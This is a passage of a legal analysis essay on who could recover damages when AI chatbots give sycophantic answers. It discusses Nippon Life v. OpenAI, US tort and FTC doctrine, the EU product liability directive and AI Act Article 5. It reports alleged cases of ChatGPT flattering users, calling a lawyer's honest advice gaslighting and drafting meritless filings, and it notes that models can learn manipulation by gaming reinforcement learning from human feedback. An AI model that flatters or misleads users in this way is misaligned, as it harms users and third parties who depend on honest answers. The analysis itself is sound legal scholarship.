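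Suppose the developer asks about a badly organised module and the assistant tells her it is fine. She reads the code herself, then decides that any tidying can wait until after the launch, and the engineer later spends a month untangling it. If the assistant's answer left her believing that the module was cleaner than it was, the honesty framing links that answer to the engineer's lost month. Under the manipulation framing, there is little wrong with the answer, because she looked at the code and made up her own mind, even though the engineer still loses the month.

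### Managers and investors

In business, a user's decision could affect an employee, a shareholder or a customer. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running an experiment on sycophancy in economically important decisions, but have not yet reported how it changes people's decisions. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, in which only the tone is flattering.

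This distinction matters for third parties. Suppose the heater manager believes that one heater in 10,000 will overheat, while the evidence suggests one in 500. If the firm sells 100,000 heaters, the manager expects 10 to overheat, but the evidence points to 200. An assistant that compromises by answering one in 5,000 implies only 20. Another assistant might warmly praise the manager's judgement but still answer one in 500. Customers are much better off with the second answer, provided that the manager notices the figure as well as the praise.

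The MIT researchers think some verbal sycophancy could help, for example by encouraging a less confident new employee. That might be harmless to customers, and could benefit them if it made the employee confident enough to report a fault. The same encouragement would be dangerous if given to a manager who had already decided to skip the safety tests. Testing only whether users make better decisions for themselves would miss this difference, because the manager could earn a bonus for a decision that harms someone else.

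### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In law, one third party has put a figure on its loss. The user, who was not a professional, had allegedly dismissed her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed with her about one of them.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), the US arm of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March. According to its complaint, Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, under a policy that covered her employer's staff. Nippon approved the claim but ended the benefits in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

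A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might have resulted from errors and omissions. He disagreed, reminded her that she had signed a release, and explained that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly answered that the lawyer had gaslighted her by invalidating her feelings, dismissing her perspective and deflecting responsibility. She fired her lawyers and began to represent herself.

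Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards. The court denied the motion in February 2025, holding that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

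Published counts of what she filed vary:

- National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives at least 44 filings.
- Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) gives at least 58 to 66.
- Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives more than 60, plus a subpoena.

The complaint itself lists more. After the motion to reopen, it lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case. In the second case, it lists 44 motions and similar documents, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask the court to accept a fact without further proof. One document appears in both groups for the second case, so the total is 87.

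Some of the filings were aimed at a person rather than a company. After one of Nippon's lawyers was injured in an accident, the court gave him more time to respond. Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove he was medically unfit, and later accused him of forgery. Another filing cited a court decision that does not exist. Dela Torre's former lawyer also has a grievance because, according to Nippon, he gave her honest advice and ChatGPT called it manipulation.

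Nippon wants OpenAI to pay about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, as The Japan News reported in *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). It also wants an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It did not name Dela Torre as a defendant. Nippon's loss is financial, which can make damages harder to recover than for a physical injury.

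It is unclear how much of this is sycophancy. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* separates four stages: explaining the law, applying it to the user's case, changing the assessment to suit the conclusion the user wants, and recommending action or drafting a document. Only the third is sycophantic. To detect it, the article proposes giving a system the same facts twice and changing only what the user seems to hope for, then changing a fact that should matter, such as whether the user signed the release. ChatGPT's answer to Dela Torre would fail this test if ChatGPT found nothing wrong with the same letter when asked neutrally. Nippon's complaint includes no such comparison, so the alleged answer could also be an ordinary mistake.

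On the honesty framing, Nippon's losses began when she came to believe that her lawyer was manipulating her and that the settlement was open to challenge. Yet the company also writes that her conduct reflected "not a legal misunderstanding" but a refusal to let go of her anger. It has a reason to stress the anger, since one of its claims, abuse of process, requires an ulterior motive. If she understood her position and wanted revenge, however, she was not misinformed in the way the honesty framing requires. The manipulation framing could still apply if ChatGPT's answer made her angrier, but not if she would have been just as angry without it.

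Nippon also claims that Dela Torre could not have filed so much without a system to draft it all, an allegation that depends on neither framing. On that account, ChatGPT harmed the company by making lawsuits easier to file. A blunt assistant with the same drafting skills could have done nearly as much damage, and the flattery matters most to the decision to start litigating.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in October 2026. The company disputes that ChatGPT can intend anything. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a research aid that "advances access to justice in courts".

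That argument has some force. People who represented themselves brought half of the new cases in US federal appeal courts in 2025, and many represent themselves because lawyers are too expensive, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. If AI companies had to pay whenever a user's lawsuit failed, they might stop helping people who have no other help. By contrast, Product Law Perspective argues that tolerating AI-assisted abuse amounts to a subsidy that defendants pay for.

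But the right to represent oneself doesn't require an assistant to agree with the user. Someone without a lawyer especially needs to be told when their case is hopeless, and an assistant that explained the release accurately would have served both Dela Torre and Nippon. Their interests would have conflicted only if her complaint had been sound. If she had proved that her lawyer pressured her into signing a blank page, Nippon might have spent just as much on its defence, but it would have had a much weaker claim to be a victim of ChatGPT.

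## What each injured party could recover

Nippon Life could put a figure on its loss because its lawyers sent it bills. Most people harmed by sycophancy have losses that are harder to measure, and courts may refuse to compensate even a measurable loss if it is purely financial. Many of the relevant US rules appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which has force in a state once its courts adopt it. Judges developed those rules in cases about accountants, employers and manufacturers, and are only beginning to decide how they apply to chatbots.

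### What a misinformed user could claim

A user who loses money by acting on a false answer would usually sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. California's standard jury instruction on fraud, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation*, requires that the defendant knew a statement was false, or made it recklessly, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* applies to a defendant who believed the statement but had no reasonable grounds to believe it. Negligent misrepresentation seems easier to apply to sycophancy, because a developer seldom wants a user to believe any particular falsehood.

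Both claims normally require a false statement of fact, such as "this code calculates every dose correctly" when it doesn't. "You've clearly thought this through" is an opinion, so a user who acted only on praise like that would have a weak claim.

The user must also have relied on the statement. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1907. Reliance* (2025), a plaintiff relied on a statement if it substantially influenced what they did and they probably would not have done it otherwise. The statement need not have been the only reason, which helps users of sycophantic assistants because they usually had their own reasons before they asked.

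Reliance must also be reasonable. *CACI No. 1908. Reasonable Reliance* includes a ruling that courts judge this in light of the person's own knowledge and experience. A first-time investor might reasonably believe an answer that a fund manager should have checked.

Courts have two ways to measure the loss. The lost-bargain measure gives buyers what they would have had if the statement they relied on had been true, while the out-of-pocket measure covers only what they lost by relying on it. In *BDO Seidman, LLP v. Mindis Acquisition* (2003), a company had bought a business whose inventory turned out to be worth less than the audited accounts showed. A jury awarded the buyer $44 million against the accountants under the lost-bargain measure, but the Supreme Court of Georgia ordered a new trial using the out-of-pocket measure.

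Suppose a user pays $60,000 for a café after an assistant wrongly confirms the seller's profit figures. The café is worth $40,000, but would have been worth $90,000 if the figures had been right. The user also pays $5,000 in fees for the purchase loan.

- The out-of-pocket loss is the $20,000 overpayment plus the $5,000 in fees, or $25,000.
- The lost bargain is $90,000 minus $40,000, or $50,000.

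The user could probably recover only the smaller sum from the assistant's developer. The Georgia court reasoned that lost-bargain damages stop a fraudster from keeping the gains from a deception, but the accountants were not a party to the sale and had gained nothing from it. A developer that didn't sell the café is in much the same position. Most states use the out-of-pocket measure for negligence, and *Steineke v. Delzer*, a South Dakota case, explains that courts award the lost bargain to make deliberate deception unprofitable.

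Financial claims of this kind fall under section 552 of the Restatement. Under that rule, as set out in the Kansas case *Rinehart v Morton Buildings Inc*, the defendant must have supplied the false information in the course of business, to guide others in their business transactions, and the plaintiff must belong to the group it was meant to guide. Someone who leaves a marriage on an assistant's advice is probably outside this rule. The café buyer has a better argument, because the assistant's answer went to one person who had asked for it. By contrast, the law firm Severson describes a claim over an allegedly false certification that chickens had been humanely raised, which failed because the advertising addressed the general public. Courts have not yet tested whether a chatbot's answer counts as information that its developer supplied for one user's guidance.

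Physical harm instead falls under section 311, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania applied this division in a 2024 case. A successful plaintiff under section 311 can recover medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. The Supreme Court of California has applied the section to a parole officer whose reassurance allegedly made a woman less careful about a parolee, who then killed her. Scott Winters's claim that ChatGPT reassured him hours before his embolism resembles that case more closely than a claim over a bad investment.

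### Undue influence and the price of autonomy

Undue influence is the nearest legal counterpart to manipulation. In US contract law it means unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or who is justified in trusting the persuader to look after their welfare. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher alleged that school officials came to his home soon after police had arrested and released him, when he had not slept for 40 hours, and talked him into resigning. The appeal court rejected his claims of fraud and duress but let him try to undo the resignation on the ground of undue influence, which did not require him to have believed anything false.

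The usual remedy is to cancel the transaction, with each side returning what it received. That works when the persuader is also the other party to the deal, as the school district was, but an AI company usually isn't. If a user sells a house after an AI has spent months flattering their instinct for the property market, the contract is with a buyer who knew nothing about the flattery. The sale will normally stand if the buyer acted in good faith and paid for the house, so the user could at most undo their subscription to the AI.

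The doctrine would be more useful if an assistant flattered users into buying something from its developer. A court would still have to decide whether users are justified in trusting a chatbot as they might trust a lawyer or a carer. Companies that warn users not to rely on their chatbots would argue that such trust is unjustified.

Some plaintiffs have tried consumer law. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, allege in a suit over his suicide that OpenAI used clinical empathy and open-ended prompting to modify users' feelings and behaviour. They bring this claim under California's unfair competition law, alongside claims for wrongful death and defective design. The claim is close to a complaint of manipulation, but the law generally lets private plaintiffs recover only money the company took from them,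 so on its own the claim might produce only a refund.

Users might also recover damages for emotional distress. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for psychological harm, Tech Observer reports. His six claims include product liability and emotional distress. In Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), a lawyer argues that aggravated depression, anxiety and addiction should be enough for such claims, without a catastrophe like suicide or hospitalisation. But US courts have traditionally allowed claims for distress alone mainly where the defendant behaved outrageously or put the plaintiff in physical danger.

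Even a rule that readily compensated distress would leave out many manipulated users, because flattery generally makes people feel better. The woman who took the job abroad was never distressed. If she was injured, the injury was to her deliberation, which distress measures poorly.

Lost autonomy is harder to value than pain because it is harder to detect and prove. Neither has a market price, but juries routinely put a figure on pain, since people can describe it and doctors can often confirm what caused it. Someone whose judgement has weakened may notice nothing, and nobody can establish how much longer the woman would have thought about her father if the assistant had been less encouraging.

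Courts have occasionally avoided this problem by awarding a fixed sum. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a disabled woman in England had a healthy child after a surgeon negligently performed her sterilisation. The House of Lords refused to make the hospital pay for the child's upbringing, but awarded her £15,000 for losing the chance to live as she had planned.

Israel's Supreme Court went further in *Daaka v Carmel Hospital* (1999). Doctors had operated on a patient's shoulder without her informed consent. The court found she would probably have agreed anyway, but still compensated her for the violation of her autonomy. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), by contrast, the English Court of Appeal refused to add a separate award for lost autonomy where a patient had not given informed consent to an operation.

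Extending such awards to sycophancy would be a considerable step, because an assistant only talks to the user, whereas a surgeon who operates without consent does something to the patient's body. The number of claimants would also be a problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and paying $100 to 1% of them would have cost $500 million. A court would also need a way to distinguish those users from the other 99%, who had read much the same compliments.

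Courts award nominal damages, often a single dollar, when someone has violated a right without causing a measurable loss. These damages are available for wrongs such as trespass and battery, but not for negligence, which requires actual damage. A manipulated user who suffered no actual damage therefore could not recover anything by suing for negligence.

### Third parties and physical injury

Section 311 also protects people who never received the false information. A person who negligently gives false information is liable if the recipient reasonably relies on it and injures someone whom the first person should have expected the recipient's action to endanger.

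The most relevant case, *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (Supreme Court of California, 1997), is about excessive praise. A 13-year-old student alleged that her school's vice-principal had sexually assaulted her. Four school districts where he used to work had recommended him warmly, although they allegedly knew of complaints about his sexual misconduct. One official wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend" the vice-principal for any position.

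The districts argued that their letters contained no false statement because they had not mentioned the complaints. The court rejected this argument. It called the letters "misleading half-truths" and held that people who write references owe third parties a duty not to misrepresent someone's character where this creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. The girl had not seen the letters, but her claim didn't require her to have relied on them. In an earlier ruling in the case, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the appeal court noted that an injured plaintiff might not even know that the statement existed. The Supreme Court had to assume that her allegations were true, so it decided only that she could pursue the claim.

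This reasoning would help the customer with the burned hand, or a patient whose doctor acted on a sycophantic answer. It would also help explain why a selection of true facts can count as misrepresentation. But the districts allegedly knew about the complaints they left out, whereas an AI company usually knows nothing about a particular heater or diagnosis. The company would argue that it could not have foreseen the injury.

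The court also rejected the argument that liability would stop people from writing references. Former employers could give a full account, or confirm the dates of employment without expressing an opinion. Similarly, an assistant can point out the problems with a plan or decline to judge whether it is safe.

The requirement of reasonable reliance means that one person's carelessness can weaken a third party's claim. If a doctor was foolish to trust a chatbot, the developer can argue that the reliance was unreasonable and that section 311 does not apply. This weakens the patient's claim against the developer, even though the patient had no control over the doctor or the developer.

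Section 311 doesn't cover harm that is only emotional or financial, so the sister whose brother never apologised for missing her wedding would get nothing. Jane Doe would need other claims, such as defamation, to recover for her fear and damaged reputation.

### Third parties and financial loss

A third party who has lost only money has to use section 552, which protects people who relied on the information themselves. Nippon Life never believed what ChatGPT allegedly told Dela Torre, so this rule would not cover its legal costs. A bank that lent money based on a business plan an assistant had endorsed might have a stronger claim. Section 552 can cover someone if the supplier knows the recipient will pass the information to them. If the user had told the assistant that the bank would read the plan, the bank could argue that the developer knew, though it is unclear whether a sentence in a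 chat log counts as a company's knowledge.

In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Ward Farnsworth gives two broader reasons for courts to be cautious about financial losses. People who deal with each other can often allocate financial risks by contract, and one careless act can cause losses to an indefinite number of people. If a truck destroys a bridge, for example, a restaurant on the far side generally cannot sue the driver for its lost business.

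The first reason is weak in a case like Nippon's, because the company had no chance to negotiate with OpenAI over what ChatGPT told Dela Torre. The second is stronger, because a model answers millions of people whose decisions affect many others. Farnsworth also rejects the idea that financial losses matter less because they are only money, calling it "mostly nonsense."

### Product liability to bystanders

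Product liability could avoid the problem of reliance. In Farnsworth's example, anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller, while a buyer whose toaster won't toast has only a contract claim. Bystanders' right to sue over physical injuries is well established. A plaintiff would still have to show that a chatbot is a product and that its sycophancy is a defect.

*Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes two cases in which people sued over software that someone else was using. In *Maynard v. Snapchat*, a driver was going more than 100 miles per hour while using a filter that displayed her speed. Victims of the crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving because users wanted to impress others on the app. Georgia's Supreme Court let their negligent-design claim proceed in 2022. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal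 judge found enough evidence for a trial over whether a defect in the Autopilot driving system contributed to a bystander's death.

The Snapchat case is the closer comparison for sycophancy because the driver made the dangerous choice and the software allegedly encouraged it. But unlike Snapchat's filter, which displayed a speed, an assistant produces language, which its developer can argue is information rather than a product.

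One court has rejected a broad version of this argument. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her design-defect claim to proceed, rejecting what Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes as a categorical argument about software. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

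OpenAI is still contesting three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product. The company also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. After the survivors and victims' families amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

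Twelve coordinated cases in California may provide more guidance. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege psychological harm to themselves or their relatives. Many of the plaintiffs represent users, but Adams's estate represents a bystander.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles some of these questions for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It classifies software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim.

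| Type of loss | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Covered, whether the victim was a user or a bystander |
| Psychological injury | Covered if it is medically recognised |
| Lost earnings after a covered injury | Covered |
| Pain and suffering after a covered injury | Covered as far as national law allows |
| A relative's loss because of someone else's injury | Covered if national law allows |
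| Purely financial loss | Not covered by itself |

The directive's preamble describes psychological injury as medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A user who developed a delusional illness might qualify, as might a stalking victim with post-traumatic stress disorder, but a user who merely thinks less carefully would not. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the old rules did not mention psychological harm specifically. The new rules therefore help manipulated users only if the manipulation made them ill.

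The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

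These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot, because the system is a product but each answer looks like information. Someone injured by sycophancy would argue that the defect is the model's tendency to agree, which the developer can change through training. The developer would compare the answer to the horseradish article. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the old directive still governs products that reached the market before the new one applies, regardless of when the victim sues. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, which could matter for models that developers change often.

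Not all national laws are ready. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, though its government said it would meet the deadline. Britain's Law Commission has proposed a similar change, which would treat software and AI systems as products, and is consulting on it until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### One mistake, three awards

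Suppose a manager at a software firm is about to release a program that calculates drug doses. She tells an AI assistant that the rounding code is correct and asks it to confirm this. The assistant agrees, but the code is wrong. She releases the program, and a patient receives an overdose.

The patient's injuries come to $400,000. The firm loses $50,000 withdrawing the program and compensating hospitals for the disruption. The manager has become less inclined to check her own work but has suffered no measurable loss. If the plaintiffs can prove whatever fault or defect the law requires, it was reasonable to trust the assistant, and courts apply the existing rules to chatbots, the AI company would owe the following under US law.

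| Who counts as injured | If the answer changed her decision | If she would have released the program anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The misinformed user | $50,000 | $0 |
| The manipulated user | $0 | $0 |
| The third party | $400,000 | $0 |
| All three | $450,000 | $0 |

The $50,000 goes to the firm, because the manager was acting for it and lost no money herself. The patient could recover the $400,000 under section 311 or through product liability. The manipulated user's award is zero because nobody has found a loss to measure. If a court adopted a fixed sum for lost autonomy, say $10,000, the manager would receive it in both columns, provided the court followed the Israeli approach and did not require the influence to have changed her decision.

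The AI company could also end up paying for the patient's loss indirectly. Suppose the patient sues the software firm and collects $400,000. The firm has now lost $450,000 by trusting the assistant and might try to recover all of it from the AI company. The AI company could then owe $450,000 even if the law recognised only the misinformed user's claim. But the patient would depend on the software firm being able to pay, and would get nothing from the AI company if the firm went bankrupt.

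Under the EU directive, only the patient could claim. The firm isn't a natural person and its loss is purely financial, while the manager has no medically recognised injury. The patient might receive less than $400,000 if part of that figure was for pain and suffering that national law does not compensate.

In the second column, the manager would have released the program even after a clear warning. The firm's claim fails because the assistant's answer made no difference to what she did. The patient's section 311 claim fails for the same reason, even though it didn't require the patient to rely on anything personally. A product liability claim against the AI company fails too, because the assistant's sycophancy didn't cause the overdose.

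The patient can still sue the software firm for the full $400,000, because its faulty program caused the overdose regardless of what the assistant told the manager. The manager can still object that the assistant encouraged her not to think, but she has no damages to claim without an award for lost autonomy.

The result is less clear if she would have released the program even if she had never consulted the assistant, but would have fixed the code if it had answered honestly. The Georgia court described negligence damages as putting people where they would have been without the breach of duty. If the AI company owed her a careful answer, the firm and the patient could still claim the sums in the first column. If it only had to avoid making her worse off than if she had never asked, they would get nothing from the company.

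## Who has to answer, and what must be proved

The plaintiffs in the drug-dose example would receive those awards only if they could prove whatever fault or defect the law requires. What they would have to prove depends largely on how they describe the injury.

| Accusation | What the accuser must prove | Where most of the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misled the user | A misleading statement or omission that mattered to the user's decision | The conversation |
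| The assistant manipulated the user | An influence that impaired the user's choice and, under some rules, a purpose behind it | The company's internal records |
| The company released a defective design | A danger to foreseeable victims that a reasonable change would have reduced | Tests of the model and of other versions |

The burned customer would struggle to prove the first two accusations, because both concern what happened to the manager in a conversation the customer has never seen. Adams's estate and Jane Doe have both had to seek chat logs from OpenAI. A claim about design depends less on chat logs, since anyone can test a model that is still on sale.

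Purpose is especially hard to prove from outside. Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies wrote the questions in Georgetown Law's list, which suggest what evidence an accuser would want. The officials ask whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which kept more users or sold more subscriptions, and whether executives' pay depends on measures such as daily messages per user. If a company learned that flattery sold subscriptions and released the flattering version for that reason, its purpose would be fairly clear. OpenAI has not admitted that much about GPT-4o. It knew that users in the trial liked the update, but not necessarily that flattery was the reason.

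### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests.

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision, as Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out. The company's motive is irrelevant. The FTC also doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, according to Free Press (2026), an advocacy group. This suits the honesty framing, because misinformed users can't be expected to come forward.

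Under the test given in the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't avoid and that countervailing benefits don't outweigh. The test doesn't require a misleading statement. In 1984 the FTC found that a manufacturer's failure to properly warn that its tractor could spray hot fuel on the operator was unfair but not deceptive. The accident was so rare that buyers had no particular belief about it, so the manufacturer's silence didn't mislead them.

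Unfairness is therefore the more natural charge for manipulation. If users can't tell flattery from an objective answer, they can't easily avoid its effects. But the injury must be substantial, and the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness says that emotional and other subjective harms are not ordinarily enough. An unfairness charge would help the woman who took the job abroad no more than a claim for damages would.

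Courts have applied the unfairness test to harm suffered by third parties, even though both tests protect consumers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. A federal appeal court held the company liable, although many of the people who lost money had never dealt with it. Holding a company liable for a killing by a deluded user would go much further, but the principle that a company can injure outsiders through what its customers do is already in the law.

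Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it may not want to take that step. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta points to the agency's decision to set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, as a sign that the agency is moving away from theories that may burden AI innovation. Rytr's tool could write fake product reviews, so the likely victims were shoppers who read the reviews and had never used Rytr. The FTC still pursues companies that make deceptive claims about their own AI products.

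### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement about how the deception test applies to AI. The Federal Register published it six days later as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with no effective date. Comments closed on 31 July. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed. Even a final version would not be binding law.

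The proposal is mainly about politics. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) describes companies that distort their systems' answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives", and argues that federal law overrides state laws, such as Colorado's, that it thinks would compel such distortions. The underlying theory is broader. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies have led consumers to expect systems that faithfully pursue the user's objectives. A company may therefore deceive people if it steers answers towards another objective without telling them, and a disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

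One commentator applies this theory to sycophancy. The Stanford Law School article that proposes testing a model's answers against the user's hopes also argues that keeping users engaged is an objective they did not ask for. The author calls this "my inference", notes that the FTC never mentions sycophancy or engagement, and accepts that someone would still have to prove a misleading representation, consumers' reasonable expectations and materiality.

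The inference seems reasonable, but the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, and an error that comes from the limits of the technology does not by itself raise a section 5 problem. Sycophancy is somewhere in between, because nobody at OpenAI told GPT-4o to endorse bad plans, but the company chose to train it on users' approval. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test for separating an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The distinction would probably be easier to apply to a company that kept the same training method after learning of its effects.

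Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, raises objections that would also apply to sycophancy. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are vague boasts that deception law doesn't normally cover. The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once, and that consumers often expect this. A developer could argue that users expect some friendliness along with accuracy, and the FTC would need evidence that users get more friendliness than they expect.

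The most important objection here is that advice often can't be true or false. If someone asks for help with a marriage, there may be many defensible answers, and the FTC can't establish which was best. Sayyed would limit the theory to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. The theory would then cover a wrong drug dose, but not a system telling the man who skipped his sister's wedding that he had set a healthy boundary.

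This problem can be partly avoided by testing whether the assistant assessed the boundary at all, even if nobody can say whether the boundary was healthy. If the assistant gives opposite verdicts on the same facts depending on what the user hopes to hear, a company that advertises considered advice has misdescribed its product. The FTC could prove that the advertising was false without judging anyone's family.

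### The letter from 42 attorneys general

State law gives officials more grounds to act. On 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that failing to add safeguards might violate their laws, and asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

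They use both framings. They define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which is close to the honesty framing. They also call sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy", which is the manipulation framing.

Neither description fits Suzanne Adams, who is evidently one of the dead the attorneys general list, though their letter doesn't name her. No chatbot misled her or impaired her autonomy. The attorneys general also mention domestic violence, but they don't explain how a fault defined by its effect on users extends to the people whom users hurt.

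The legal duties they cite are broader than their definitions. Companies must warn users about risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and protect children's privacy online. The duty not to market defective products covers Adams most easily, because it doesn't require proof that she was a user or a customer.

It is also unclear whether the attorneys general think a dark pattern has to be intentional. They accept that training on approval can make a model sycophantic in ways its developer didn't intend, but they also give "manipulating users to increase retention" as an example, which sounds deliberate. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on a person's choices, so a design can qualify regardless of the designer's intent. But that definition was written for screens that ask people to consent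 to the use of their data, and a court might not apply it to a chatbot's compliments.

Most of the 16 changes they request would protect users. These include a permanent warning on the screen where people type and direct notices to users who have received harmful answers. Testing before release and recalling dangerous models would protect bystanders too. They ask companies to publish a protocol on whether and when to report threats of violence to the police and others, but they don't ask companies to warn the person under threat. The complaint channels are for users, employees and contractors, and Jane Doe was none of these when she wrote to OpenAI about her stalker.

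### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does mention other people. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans placing an AI system on the market, or using one, if four conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
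- This causes the person to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, "another person" or a group.

The burned customer's injury can therefore satisfy the last condition. But the first three are about the manager, so the ban protects the customer only if the assistant manipulated or deceived the manager into skipping the tests. The ban is much harder to apply to the same injury if the manager would have skipped the tests anyway, or cynically used the assistant's endorsement to persuade the board.

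The second condition accepts an effect in place of an objective, which weakens the obstacle that the word "purposefully" seems to pose to complaints about sycophancy. Under the Act's preamble, nobody has to prove an intention to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 also recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, including by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. That describes fairly well how a model might learn to flatter. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, and they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

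Most flattery would not meet the requirement of significant harm. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count under the Commission's guidelines, so a death or a serious delusional illness could qualify, but a missed apology almost certainly would not.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, whether or not they used the system. But the fine goes to the state, so an injured bystander who wants compensation has to rely on the product liability rules or national law.

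### Knowledge and intent in *Nippon Life*

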